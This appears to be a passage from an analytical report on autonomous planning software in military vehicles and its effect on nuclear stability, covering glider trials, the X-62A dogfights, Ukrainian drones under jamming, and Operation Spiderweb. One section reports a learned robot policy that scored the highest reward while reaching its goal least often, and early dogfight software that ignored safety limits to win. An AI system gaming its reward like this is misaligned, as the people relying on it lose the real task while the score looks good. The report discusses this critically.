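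The software chooses the glider's direction using Monte Carlo tree search. It picks a direction, and a simulator generates a possible surfacing point, with random errors in the forecast currents and the glider's motion. The software simulates several dives in this way, each starting where the last one ended, then estimates the time still needed to reach the goal. It runs this simulation 5,000 or 10,000 times, giving more of the later tries to directions that have done well so far. Eight such searches run in parallel and vote on the direction to take.

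The gliders made 640 dives and covered about 1,045 kilometres in roughly three months. Darvariu and colleagues compared the planner with the standard method, which always steers the glider straight for its goal. In simulation, where both methods faced identical conditions, the planner shortened total dive time by up to 9.88% and the path by up to 16.51%. At sea the two methods had to take turns, so they met different currents. From the sea trials, Darvariu and colleagues highlight a significant gain in one deployment, where the planner shortened the path by 9.55%, although it was trying to minimise time.

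These savings are useful, though the model behind them was rough. On dives that covered 2.7 to 5.7 kilometres, the simulator's average prediction missed the true surfacing point by 1.1 to 1.6 kilometres. The trial is also some way from autonomous planning in a contested environment, because the software ran on a server ashore and sent its choices by satellite. About 89% of the transfers succeeded in early deployments, and fewer in bad weather, so each message also contained backup points for about a day. A military vehicle could not rely on this arrangement, because surfacing several times a day would expose it.

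### Layers and learned policies

Many planners divide the work into layers. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha et al., 2026) describes a global planner that computes a route from a stored map and a local planner that adjusts the route using sensor readings. The local planner is necessary because currents shift and obstacles appear during a mission, often making the global plan outdated.

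The survey also distinguishes planners by how closely they are tied to steering. In a decoupled system, the planner assumes ideal conditions and passes its route to a separate controller. A coupled system computes the route and steering together, so it can allow for how fast the vehicle turns, but this can take more computing power. A sea trial off Barbados, reported in *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026), illustrates the weakness of decoupled planning. A laptop at the surface planned a survey route for an underwater vehicle, which strayed noticeably from it. The paper attributes this to strong currents and a route calculation that ignored limits on how the vehicle could move.

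Another approximation is a learned policy, a function that turns sensor readings directly into an action. Engineers usually produce it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training takes a long time, but the finished policy runs quickly.

Deowan and Kelasidi (2026), in *Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability*, combined a global planner that favours routes far from obstacles with a learned policy that handles short-range steering. The software replans when the vehicle gets stuck, when a collision is close, or when a moving obstacle looks likely to cross the route within 2.5 seconds. They tested it only in simulation, where a small underwater robot had to rely on its own sensors in a maze resembling a swimming pool. The policy imitated hand-written rules early in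 training, and the same rules served as a baseline.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a teacher | 20% | 40% | 197.3 |
| Learned policy with a gradually withdrawn teacher | 87% | 15% | 176.4 |
| Hand-written rules alone | 80% | 10% | 40.0 |

The policy with a teacher reached the goal slightly more often than the expert rules it learned from, but it also collided more often. The numbers are rough, because each method had only 25 runs and the second row adds up to 102%, which shouldn't be possible if a collision ends the run. The difference between 20% and 87% is still too large to dismiss. Learning from rewards alone worked badly, and starting from expert rules worked much better.

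Different kinds of vehicles can share planning software. *OmniPlanner* (2026) reports that the same planning core guided a flying robot in a forest and an underwater robot in the murky water of a submarine bunker, after engineers adapted a layer that describes each machine's sensors and movement. Neither robot faced an opponent. But if planners transfer this easily, a country with good drone software may need less time to develop good software for its unmanned submarines, and outsiders could not detect that progress by counting the submarines.

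### Sharing tasks among several vehicles

A group of vehicles also has to divide up its tasks. Suppose that vehicle 1 is 10 kilometres from area X and 12 from area Y, while vehicle 2 is 11 kilometres from X and 30 from Y. If vehicle 1 takes the nearest area, vehicle 2 has to travel to Y, and together they cover 40 kilometres. If they compare distances first, vehicle 1 goes to Y and vehicle 2 goes to X, for a total of 23 kilometres. Jamming can prevent that comparison. Both vehicles might then go to X and leave Y unsearched, unless each can predict what the other will do.

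Training vehicles to cooperate is also difficult because, when a group wins, the software has to work out which vehicle's actions contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes a study in which one group of spacecraft pursued another. The study compared the group's result with the probable result if one member had acted differently. The scale of autonomy that Atyabi and colleagues take from an earlier writer places cooperation among several aircraft at levels 6 to 9, above everything a single aircraft can do alone.

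### What an opponent adds

In a standard POMDP, the probabilities *T* and *O* are fixed, so the software treats an opponent like the weather, as uncertain but unaffected by the plan. Because a human opponent responds to the plan, the planner needs game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else will choose.

Suppose the aircraft can reach the coast by route A or route B, and the opponent has enough guns to guard only one of them. The aircraft's chances of success are:

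| | Opponent guards A | Opponent guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft takes A | 20% | 90% |
| Aircraft takes B | 80% | 40% |

If the aircraft always takes A, the opponent will learn this and guard A, and the aircraft will succeed 20% of the time. If it always takes B, it will succeed 40% of the time. The best success rate that a fixed choice can guarantee is therefore 40%.

The software can also choose at random, taking A with probability *p*. If the opponent guards A, the chance of success is 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which equals 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the opponent guards B, it is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which equals 0.4 + 0.5*p*. Raising *p* lowers the first and increases the second, so the guaranteed chance of success is highest where the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 4/11, or about 36%, where the chance of success is about 58% whichever route the opponent guards.

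The aircraft mostly takes route B, even though route A offers the best odds when unguarded, because running into the guns on A is so much worse. The opponent also has to choose at random, and can hold the aircraft's odds to 58% on either route by guarding A about 45% of the time.

A planner can sometimes do better by exploiting an opponent's habit. If the opponent guards A 70% of the time, an aircraft that always takes B succeeds 68% of the time. Once the opponent notices and moves the guns to B, the success rate falls to 40%. The 58% success rate is lower than 68%, but it does not depend on guessing the opponent's habits correctly.

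Even if the opponent knows that the aircraft takes route A 36% of the time, this doesn't help him unless he also learns which route the software picked for today. A good planner in this game is therefore deliberately unpredictable. Its operators know the probabilities, but neither they nor the enemy can predict where the aircraft will fly on a given day. This is one source of Hagström's paradox about predictability.

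### The price of a readable intention

The game assumes that one side's gain is the other side's loss, but nuclear rivals also share an interest in avoiding war. Planning only for mission success can conflict with that interest. If route A passes close to the port where the rival keeps its ballistic missile submarines, a planner that only maximises success will send the aircraft past that port on about a third of its missions. An officer in the port who sees the aircraft cannot tell from its route whether it has come for the submarines or is taking a detour to photograph the battery.

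The government could forbid route A to keep the aircraft clear of the submarines. The aircraft would then always take B, and its guaranteed chance of success would drop from 58% to 40%. The drop would be smaller if there were several harmless routes, because the software could choose among them at random. A government might therefore pay for the extra fuel that a longer, harmless route requires.

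A planner that chooses at random fits Sacks's claim that uncertainty makes attackers hold back, but it does not fit Sacks's idea of a predictable blockade as a tripwire. A navy that announces where its vehicles will respond, and keeps to it, gives up some of the advantage of surprise. It may be able to combine predictability with surprise by announcing a boundary and choosing at random only inside it.

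### Inferring where a vehicle is going

If unpredictable planning hides a vehicle's intentions, a defender may try to infer them from its movements. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Strategic Inference of Adversarial Navigation Objectives for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, study this problem for a foreign unmanned submarine that enters territorial waters. It might be heading for a commercial port, a submarine cable landing point or a research facility. The defender knows the currents and roughly how the intruder's planner works, but not its destination.

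Hu and Yang assume that the intruder follows the fastest route, which bends to use the current. The defender compares the observed track with the fastest route to each possible destination and selects the destination that makes the track most probable. Hu and Yang study this only in simulation, with an intruder that moves at up to 1.5 metres per second relative to the water and a defender that watches for 800 seconds. Their baseline intruder points straight at its destination and ignores the current.

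In a rotating current, the fastest routes revealed on average about twice as much information about the intruder's destination as steering straight did. The two were about equal for the nearest destination tested, but for the farthest, the variance of the defender's estimate was 3.1 times as high when the intruder steered straight. In a current that ran along a channel, the ratio was only about 1.1 for a destination in the middle of the range. The fastest route depends on the destination in more ways than a straight line does, so in these cases a more efficient planner also made the destination easier to infer.

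The defender's position matters even more. In one scenario, a defending vehicle could move at 3 metres per second, twice the intruder's speed through the water. It collected 91.5% of the available information when it followed the best search path, but only 1.6% when it stayed where it started. A fixed sensor may therefore detect an intruder without revealing much about its purpose.

Hu and Yang also find that small random movements do not hide an intruder's destination. In their model, no amount of jitter around the route makes the defender's estimate worse, because rapid variations in steering average out. In the two-route game, by contrast, the software picks a whole route at random. Hu and Yang do not model an intruder that does this, or one that first heads for a false target. Their intruder does not take the defender's inference into account.

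The results could help crisis stability, because a defender that can tell a cable survey from an approach to a submarine base has less reason to shoot at the survey vehicle. But the method works best against a vehicle that is not trying to hide its destination. An intruder can disguise its destination by taking a slower route, which uses more of its limited energy, and a defender who trusts the method too much would then be confident about the wrong destination.

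### Deception, unfamiliar conditions and badly specified goals

The example of the two valleys shows how deception works against a planner. The software's calculation uses a 60% chance that the sensor detects a battery in the north. Suppose the battery's commander has switched the radar off. Silence is then equally likely wherever the battery is, so it provides no evidence of the battery's location, and the probability of north should stay at 62%. The software still computes 42% and sends the aircraft south. If the aircraft listens twice more and again hears nothing, the figure falls to about 13%. The arithmetic is correct each time, but the software assigns more and more probability to a false conclusion because its value for *O* no longer holds.

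Designers can add the possibility of a silent radar to the model, but then they have to estimate how often the opponent will keep its radars silent. The opponent can choose how often to do this, and can switch to another trick, such as a decoy transmitter, if silence stops working.

A learned policy may also fail in conditions absent from its training. In Deowan and Kelasidi's simulations, the robot coped well with moderate clutter and obstacles moving at up to 1.5 metres per second, with a success rate of 82.8% and a collision rate of 1.1%. Its performance worsened mainly when many obstacles moved at 3 metres per second, five times the robot's own top speed. More importantly, the obstacles followed scripted paths and never reacted to the robot, so the results may not hold against a patrol boat hunting it, even at speeds the robot handled well.

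One remedy is self-play, in which copies of the software train against each other. In *AgilePE* (2026), small drones learned pursuit and evasion this way, then flew against each other in an arena fitted with motion-tracking cameras. The paper notes that model predictive control, a common alternative that repeatedly computes the best moves over a short period ahead, depends on an accurate model of how the adversary moves. Self-play produces opponents without anyone having to write such a model. However, it produces only the tactics that the software discovers in its simulator, and a human opponent may use a net, decoy or jammer that the simulator does not include.

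The planner can also fail when everything works as designed, if its goal is wrong. In Deowan and Kelasidi's results, the policy with the highest average reward, 197.3, reached its destination least often. The robot earned points for surviving, making progress and staying upright, and it could collect many of them before it crashed or ran out of time. The reward alone did not show this problem, which is why the researchers also counted arrivals and collisions.

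Planning software for a military vehicle might leave out a political constraint, such as a neighbour's border. Engineers can add a penalty for crossing the border, but the software may still plan a crossing when the gain is large enough. A hard limit is safer. Darvariu and colleagues drew a boundary around the area where two of their gliders worked, to keep them out of a wind farm and shipping lanes. The current could still push a glider over the boundary, but as soon as the glider surfaced and reported its position, it received orders to head for the centre of the area.

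### The X-62A air combat trials

The best-documented test of learned software against a human opponent in the air involves the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in the Air Combat Evolution programme. The task was dogfighting, close combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The software has to predict the other aircraft's next turn, choose its own and revise that choice within moments.

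The programme began in simulators. In August 2020, software flying a simulated F-16 beat an experienced fighter pilot, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) gives the score as five to nil. But the winning software had not yet learned to follow safety rules, such as those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Its goal was to win, and a manoeuvre that would endanger a real crew does no harm in a simulator.

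In December 2022 four organisations flew their software on the real aircraft against simulated adversaries. Programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Even a well-understood aircraft behaved somewhat differently outside the simulator, which is mild evidence for Horowitz's warning about situations that designers did not foresee.

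The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. Over two weeks, the X-62A progressed from defensive flying to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the software but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while its software pursued a crewed jet, according to Copp (2024) in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

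Hefron told reporters that the trials were meant to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat, and they support that claim. They provide much less evidence about whether the software fights better than a pilot, because officials declined to disclose how often it won. Withholding the result may itself affect stability, since a rival air force has to guess it, and Rickli argued that believing an adversary has a capability can be enough to prompt a destabilising response.

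The trials also show how hard it is to vouch for software that keeps changing. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but each flight provides only limited evidence about later versions of the software.

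Even without those changes, 21 flights would be a small sample. If one unchanged version had completed all of them without a failure, the usual 95% confidence calculation would still allow a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight. That calculation also holds only if future flights resemble the tests, which an opponent will try to prevent. A weakness that appears in one encounter out of a thousand may never show up in a trial, but an opponent who finds it can create that encounter on purpose.

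D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that, in later tests in April 2026, the X-62A's software used live data from an infrared sensor to steer towards airborne targets and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. The software had to estimate the target from what the sensor picked up, but Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions no attempt by a target to jam or mislead the sensor.

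Kohler also describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Such rules make assurance easier because testers only have to show that a separate check will stop the vehicle from crossing a limit, rather than predict every choice the planner might make. But if the limit is a line on a map, the check needs to know where the vehicle is, so an opponent who sends false satellite signals could defeat the planner and the check together.

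DARPA (2026) announced in July that software was also flying a standard F-16, converted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in war. Practice dogfights within visual range are now routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next step is combat at longer distances. At those distances, the software depends entirely on sensors and data links, so an opponent has more opportunities to deceive it. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are in their largest evaluations so far.

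Larger evaluations can include more aircraft, more jamming and more skilled opposing pilots, but testers can reproduce only methods they know or can imagine. Armed forces have good reason to keep their best jamming techniques and decoys secret until a war, so that opponents can't train against them. A government could therefore enter a crisis with a planner that has passed every test and not know whether it will work against its opponent.

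## Ukraine's drones: flying through jamming and striking nuclear-capable bombers

In Ukraine, both sides have for years used the kind of jamming that testers struggle to reproduce. It has especially disrupted first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that carry an explosive charge and are steered into a target by an operator wearing video goggles. Ukraine has responded to Russian jamming with onboard software. In June 2025, it used FPV drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

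### How jamming cuts a drone off, and what software can replace

An FPV drone depends on two radio links, one for the operator's commands and one for the video it sends back. Larger drones also receive satellite positioning signals. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

A jammer close to the target has a large advantage over a distant operator, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 250 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its operator, the operator is 40 times as far away, so in open air the jammer needs only 1/1,600 of the operator's transmitting power to match the operator's signal at the drone. As the drone descends, hills and buildings weaken the operator's signal further. Satellite signals are even easier to drown out, because they come from some 20,000 kilometres up. To block the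 video, the noise must reach the operator's receiver, where it competes with the signal from the drone's small transmitter.

Russia's portable jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, while larger stations disrupt signals over much wider areas, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with drone manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. She adds that Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

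Onboard software can partly replace each lost signal. The simplest substitute for the operator's commands is a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. The software replaces satellite positioning by comparing roads and rivers in the camera image with stored satellite pictures. It replaces the operator's aim by following an object the operator has marked on the screen and steering towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module for this that consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. One pilot credited such guidance with a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025).

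### Success rates with and without onboard guidance

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these estimates, but some of the companies sell the software. The figures do not come from a trial in which drones with and without it attacked the same targets. Highly skilled operators already reach 30–50% without autonomous navigation, so they have less to gain than beginners.

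The CSIS study adds that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This is not separate evidence that the software works, because it roughly follows from the success rates. At 12%, a unit needs about eight drones on average for each hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3.

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months with a Ukrainian FPV team, reports from his own counts that 43% of the team's sorties hit their target and exploded. The figure drops to 20–30% if it includes missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%.

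These numbers allow a rough check on Bondar's. All of the hits came from the 69% of sorties that enemy jamming did not stop, so the hit rate among those sorties was 62% (43 out of 69). Excluding the other two kinds of radio failure raises the rate to about 68%. If the drones lost to radio failure would otherwise have hit as often as the rest, drones that did not need a radio link would come close to Bondar's 70%. Software cannot fix the roughly 10% of sorties in which the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to explode.

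Other figures are similar but no better documented. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports an improvement from 30–50% to around 80%. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes a Russian Telegram channel that credits Ukraine's Hornet drone with a success rate above 80%. A Russian channel has little reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, although it may want to alarm Russian commanders into acting.

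Use of the software has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones began receiving AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026 and began hitting supply convoys far behind the front. The analyst Rob Lee says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that these drones are getting through Russian jamming, and that the Hornet costs less than $5,000. The Hornet's software draws boxes around possible targets during flight, but some are false alarms.

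Better software is one reason for Ukraine's improved position in 2026, but an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gives much more credit to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery.

### Guidance near the target is not mission planning

By the last stretch of the flight, which UNITED24 Media (2026) describes as the final several hundred metres, the operator has already found the target and decided to attack it. Over that distance, the software only has to keep the marked object in view and correct the drone's course.

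Ukraine's defence ministry described a more capable system in June 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where software takes over navigation, recognises military equipment and guides the final dive. AI also helps plan the route around radar coverage, terrain and the positions of Russian jammers, but only before launch.

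Long-range drones depend even more on preparation. They have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and CSIS reports that a typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The Lyutyi can fly parts of the route by itself, but a person does most of the steering on the final approach. With an FPV drone that has last-stretch guidance, a person flies the route and software flies the end. In both cases, people on the ground choose the course of action.

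The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, concluded that drones with machine learning could perform tasks they had trained for but needed human help to adapt to battlefield conditions. The American V-BAT reconnaissance drone is a partial exception. Its maker, Shield AI, told Bondar that the drone's software recognises hazards and adapts the flight path. In 2024 a V-BAT passed a test against seven jammers, then flew into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery. It sent back the battery's coordinates for a rocket strike, so it still had a working communications link.

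In the best-known report of full autonomy, the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters with no video link had attacked whatever they recognised in an area near Bakhmut during a 2024 test, hitting "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence of such killings, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats them as unconfirmed. If the account is true, these drones, like the Harpy, had authority to attack but little ability to plan. The ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets.

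Russia may have gone further toward full autonomy. Notes to The AI Policy Podcast mention a report in which Bondar claims Russia has likely used a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. UNITED24 Media describes a Russian drone carrying more than 100 gigabytes of stored images that might let it pick targets without a human operator.

### Jamming, autonomy and arms-race stability

Whether a drone can get past a jammer depends partly on how far away its software can recognise a target. Recognition once worked at about 300 metres, roughly the edge of the area that a portable jammer protects. In combat it now works at an average of one kilometre, so the drone can lock on before it reaches the jamming. Other things being equal, extending a jammer's reach from 250 metres to one kilometre takes about 16 times the power, and extending it to two kilometres, the software's range in the best conditions,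 takes 64 times. A stronger jammer also disrupts more of its own side's drones.

Russian troops have therefore also begun painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse drone software trained on the shapes of ordinary ones, Euromaidan Press reports. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining the software on new images. They also encrypt the software, because an opponent who captures a drone can copy the hardware within weeks.

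A simpler way to avoid jamming than autonomy is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unrolls as it flies, instead of by radio. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The operator keeps a clear picture and full control, which removes much of the need for onboard decisions. But the cable can snag, the drone cannot circle a target, and the cable cannot reach distant targets such as a refinery 1,000 kilometres away. In 2025, Jajcay put the cost at about twice that of a radio-controlled model.

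Weapons can overcome jamming without onboard AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' greater accuracy to better satellite navigation. When jamming fails, defenders have to shoot weapons down, and attackers can respond by sending more. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, cites President Zelenskyy as saying that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. At a kill rate of 55%, 45 of every 100 drones get through. If Ukraine raised the rate to 77.5%, half as many would get through, and Russia would have to send twice as many drones to get the same number through.

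The contest over jamming is bad for arms-race stability in conventional weapons. Each improvement gives the other side a reason to respond, and the responses are cheap and quick. Counting drones would not reveal progress in software, so the race is also hard to limit by agreement. Russia and Ukraine are at war and lose people to each other's drones every day. Nuclear rivals at peace have more time and weaker reasons to match every change, so this evidence may apply less to them. The contest also does not by itself show that either side wants more nuclear weapons.

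### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, puts the number at 117 first-person-view (FPV) drones. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying brought the trucks to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. The roofs of the wooden containers then opened by remote control, and the drones took off. An FPV drone can fly little more than ten kilometres, but the trucks let Ukraine reach bases as far as 4,000 kilometres from its territory.

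The SBU named four air bases as targets: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo. Their aircraft included Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and counted towards the limits of New START, the treaty that then restricted American and Russian strategic weapons (Liang, *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, 2025). The bombers also launch conventional cruise missiles, and SBU video shows several with these already under their wings, according to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025).

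Ukraine's General Staff claimed hits on 41 aircraft, and Kyiv said it had disabled 34% of Russia's strategic bombers, the Kyiv Independent reported. Independent counts are much lower, according to Liang and TWZ, the Warsaw research institute OSW, The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*, and American officials whose estimates appear in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

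| Count | Tu-95MS | Tu-22M3 | All aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's General Staff | No breakdown | No breakdown | 41 hit |
| American officials | No breakdown | No breakdown | About 20 hit, 10 or 11 destroyed |
| TWZ | 6, more likely 7 destroyed | 4 destroyed | At least 10 bombers destroyed |
| Liang | 7 destroyed | 4 destroyed | 12 destroyed, including a cargo aircraft |
| OSW | 8 destroyed or damaged | 4 destroyed or damaged | 12 bombers destroyed or damaged |
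| The Insider | Several | Several | 15 destroyed on satellite images, up to 23 in drone footage |

The counts differ partly because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it, and some warheads may have failed. Cloud covered some of the bases, and Russian crews quickly removed wreckage. Two A-50 radar aircraft in the video may already have been out of service, since at least one lacked engines.

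The evidence best supports a total of about a dozen aircraft destroyed. OSW estimates that Russia's strategic aviation lost nearly 10% of its striking power. If Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, an estimate Liang cites, losing seven would be a loss of about 13% of that type. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked Tu-160s, Russia's other treaty-counted bomber, but Liang found no evidence that it destroyed any. Russia cannot easily replace its losses because it stopped building the Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 decades ago.

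Russia's visible response was conventional. Its crews cleared the debris, moved aircraft and wrote the names of the lost bombers on glide bombs bound for Ukraine. TWZ expected Russia to spread its bombers over more bases, which would make them less effective against Ukraine. Dispersal makes it harder to destroy many bombers at once, but a rival that sees nuclear-capable aircraft leaving their main bases in a crisis may suspect preparations for an attack.

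### How much the drones decided

Early reports credited AI with much of the success. OSW describes AI-guided drones taking off autonomously and calls the attack the first mass use of such weapons. According to the SBU's narrower account, operators flew the drones, but some that lost their signal "switched to performing the mission using artificial intelligence along a pre-planned route". The warhead then went off automatically on contact with its target. TWZ could not confirm this.

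Winberg, in *We have the technology!*, studied the released videos and found little or no evidence of AI targeting. The videos show the screen of ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists. The drones flew a preset route, sometimes for more than six kilometres with help from GPS, then waited in the air for a pilot. The pilot connected through the Russian mobile phone network, probably with the truck as a relay, and landed the drone on a weak point of the bomber. Russian defences had not prepared to jam mobile phone signals, so most drones may not have needed a backup for that connection.

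Winberg also explains how a drone that had lost contact with its operator could have hit a bomber without recognising it. Planners could have entered the coordinates of a parking place where intelligence expected an aircraft, then programmed the drone to land there and explode. The drone would then have been following a script, even if the SBU called it artificial intelligence. The target was stationary and the attacker could study it in advance, as in the attack on the submarine at Novorossiysk.

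The human work was much harder. Preparation took a year and a half, agents smuggled the drones into Russia in parts, and Winberg estimates that the attack required more than 100 pilots. A state that wanted to repeat the operation would need an intelligence network more than better planning software.

### Johnson's argument about swarms

Five years before the attack, James Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that swarms of autonomous drones could endanger nuclear forces. A single cheap drone poses little threat to a modern air defence, but hundreds that coordinate their movements might overwhelm it. If swarms can also find missiles and submarines that now survive by hiding, a government may doubt that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, and in a crisis it might use them before it loses them.

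Johnson describes four ways a state might use such swarms:

- They could find and follow mobile missile launchers.
- They could help nuclear or conventional missiles to reach their targets.
- They could disable air defences and early-warning systems before a larger attack, or defend against one by intercepting missiles.
- In the sea, they could search for submarines and attack them.

Like Rickli, Johnson holds that the mere belief that such an attack could succeed would be destabilising. A state that fears for its forces might, for example, drop a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson also warns that states might deploy unreliable autonomous weapons. Johnson acknowledges that experts disagree about whether drones could find submarines in the open ocean, and that swarms could make a state's own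 forces safer by defending them.

Spiderweb supports the first part of this argument, because cheap drones destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft at bases that Russia had treated as out of reach. The drones were not a swarm in Johnson's sense, since each had its own pilot or followed its own route. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukraine had not yet fielded drones that communicate and adapt together, so software did not make the bombers vulnerable.

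The attack also illustrates Johnson's concern about mixing nuclear and conventional forces. Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack the bombers, which were launching cruise missiles at its territory, but the attack also reduced Russia's nuclear forces. If Russia had interpreted the raid as the start of a campaign against its nuclear deterrent, Ukraine could have caused inadvertent escalation by defending itself.

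Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which counts against any claim that a conventional attack on nuclear-capable forces must quickly lead to nuclear use. But Johnson's claim is about increased risk, and one raid without nuclear use is weak evidence about a small risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear use after such a raid is 10% under one theory and 1% under another, and an observer thinks the two theories are equally likely. After a raid with no nuclear use, the observer should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to about 48%.

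Spiderweb also lacked most of the conditions for use-or-lose pressure. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that the raid was preparing for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The drones arrived by surprise and soon ran out, so Russia did not face a long period of mounting losses in which it might consider firing. Above all, the attack did not touch Russia's ballistic missile submarines or land-based missiles, so its second-strike force remained.

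A smaller nuclear power could face a very different choice. If one state has 300 warheads and another has 60, and each keeps 50 of them on bombers at known airfields, a raid that destroys 40 of the bomber warheads would leave the first state with 260, or 87% of its arsenal. After the same loss, the second would have 20, or 33%, and may not expect those to survive another raid.

Larger powers also worry about such attacks. Liang reports that, the day after the attack, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told an industry conference that Americans might look at it and ask what they would do in Russia's place. Bombers are the easiest part of a large nuclear force to attack this way, because they are big, stand in the open and return to the same runways.

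## Could unmanned vehicles track ballistic missile submarines?

A rival has to find a ballistic missile submarine on patrol before attacking it, whereas Ukraine already knew where to find the bombers it destroyed in Operation Spiderweb. Johnson fears that large numbers of autonomous vehicles could find these submarines. The public evidence suggests that the vehicles might occasionally find one, but could not follow a whole fleet for weeks. Specialists disagree about how long that will remain true.

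### Five tasks for the attacker

To disarm a fleet of missile submarines at sea, an attacker has to search the patrol areas, detect a faint signal, identify it as a missile submarine, trail the submarine for as long as the crisis lasts, and then attack every submarine at almost the same time. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a Brookings Institution fellow who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, examines every step except the attack. He concludes that over the next 20 years new technology will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them.

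| Task | What the vehicle has to plan | How the submarine's side can disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Which waters to cover, and in what pattern, on a limited battery | Patrol a larger area and keep the routes secret |
| Detection | When to slow down and listen, and how faint a signal to count | Build quieter submarines, add noise |
| Identification | Whether to approach a contact, and how closely | Send out decoys that sound like a submarine |
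| Trailing | How to stay within range, unheard, on a route it does not know | Speed up, turn, or lead the vehicle past hidden sensors |
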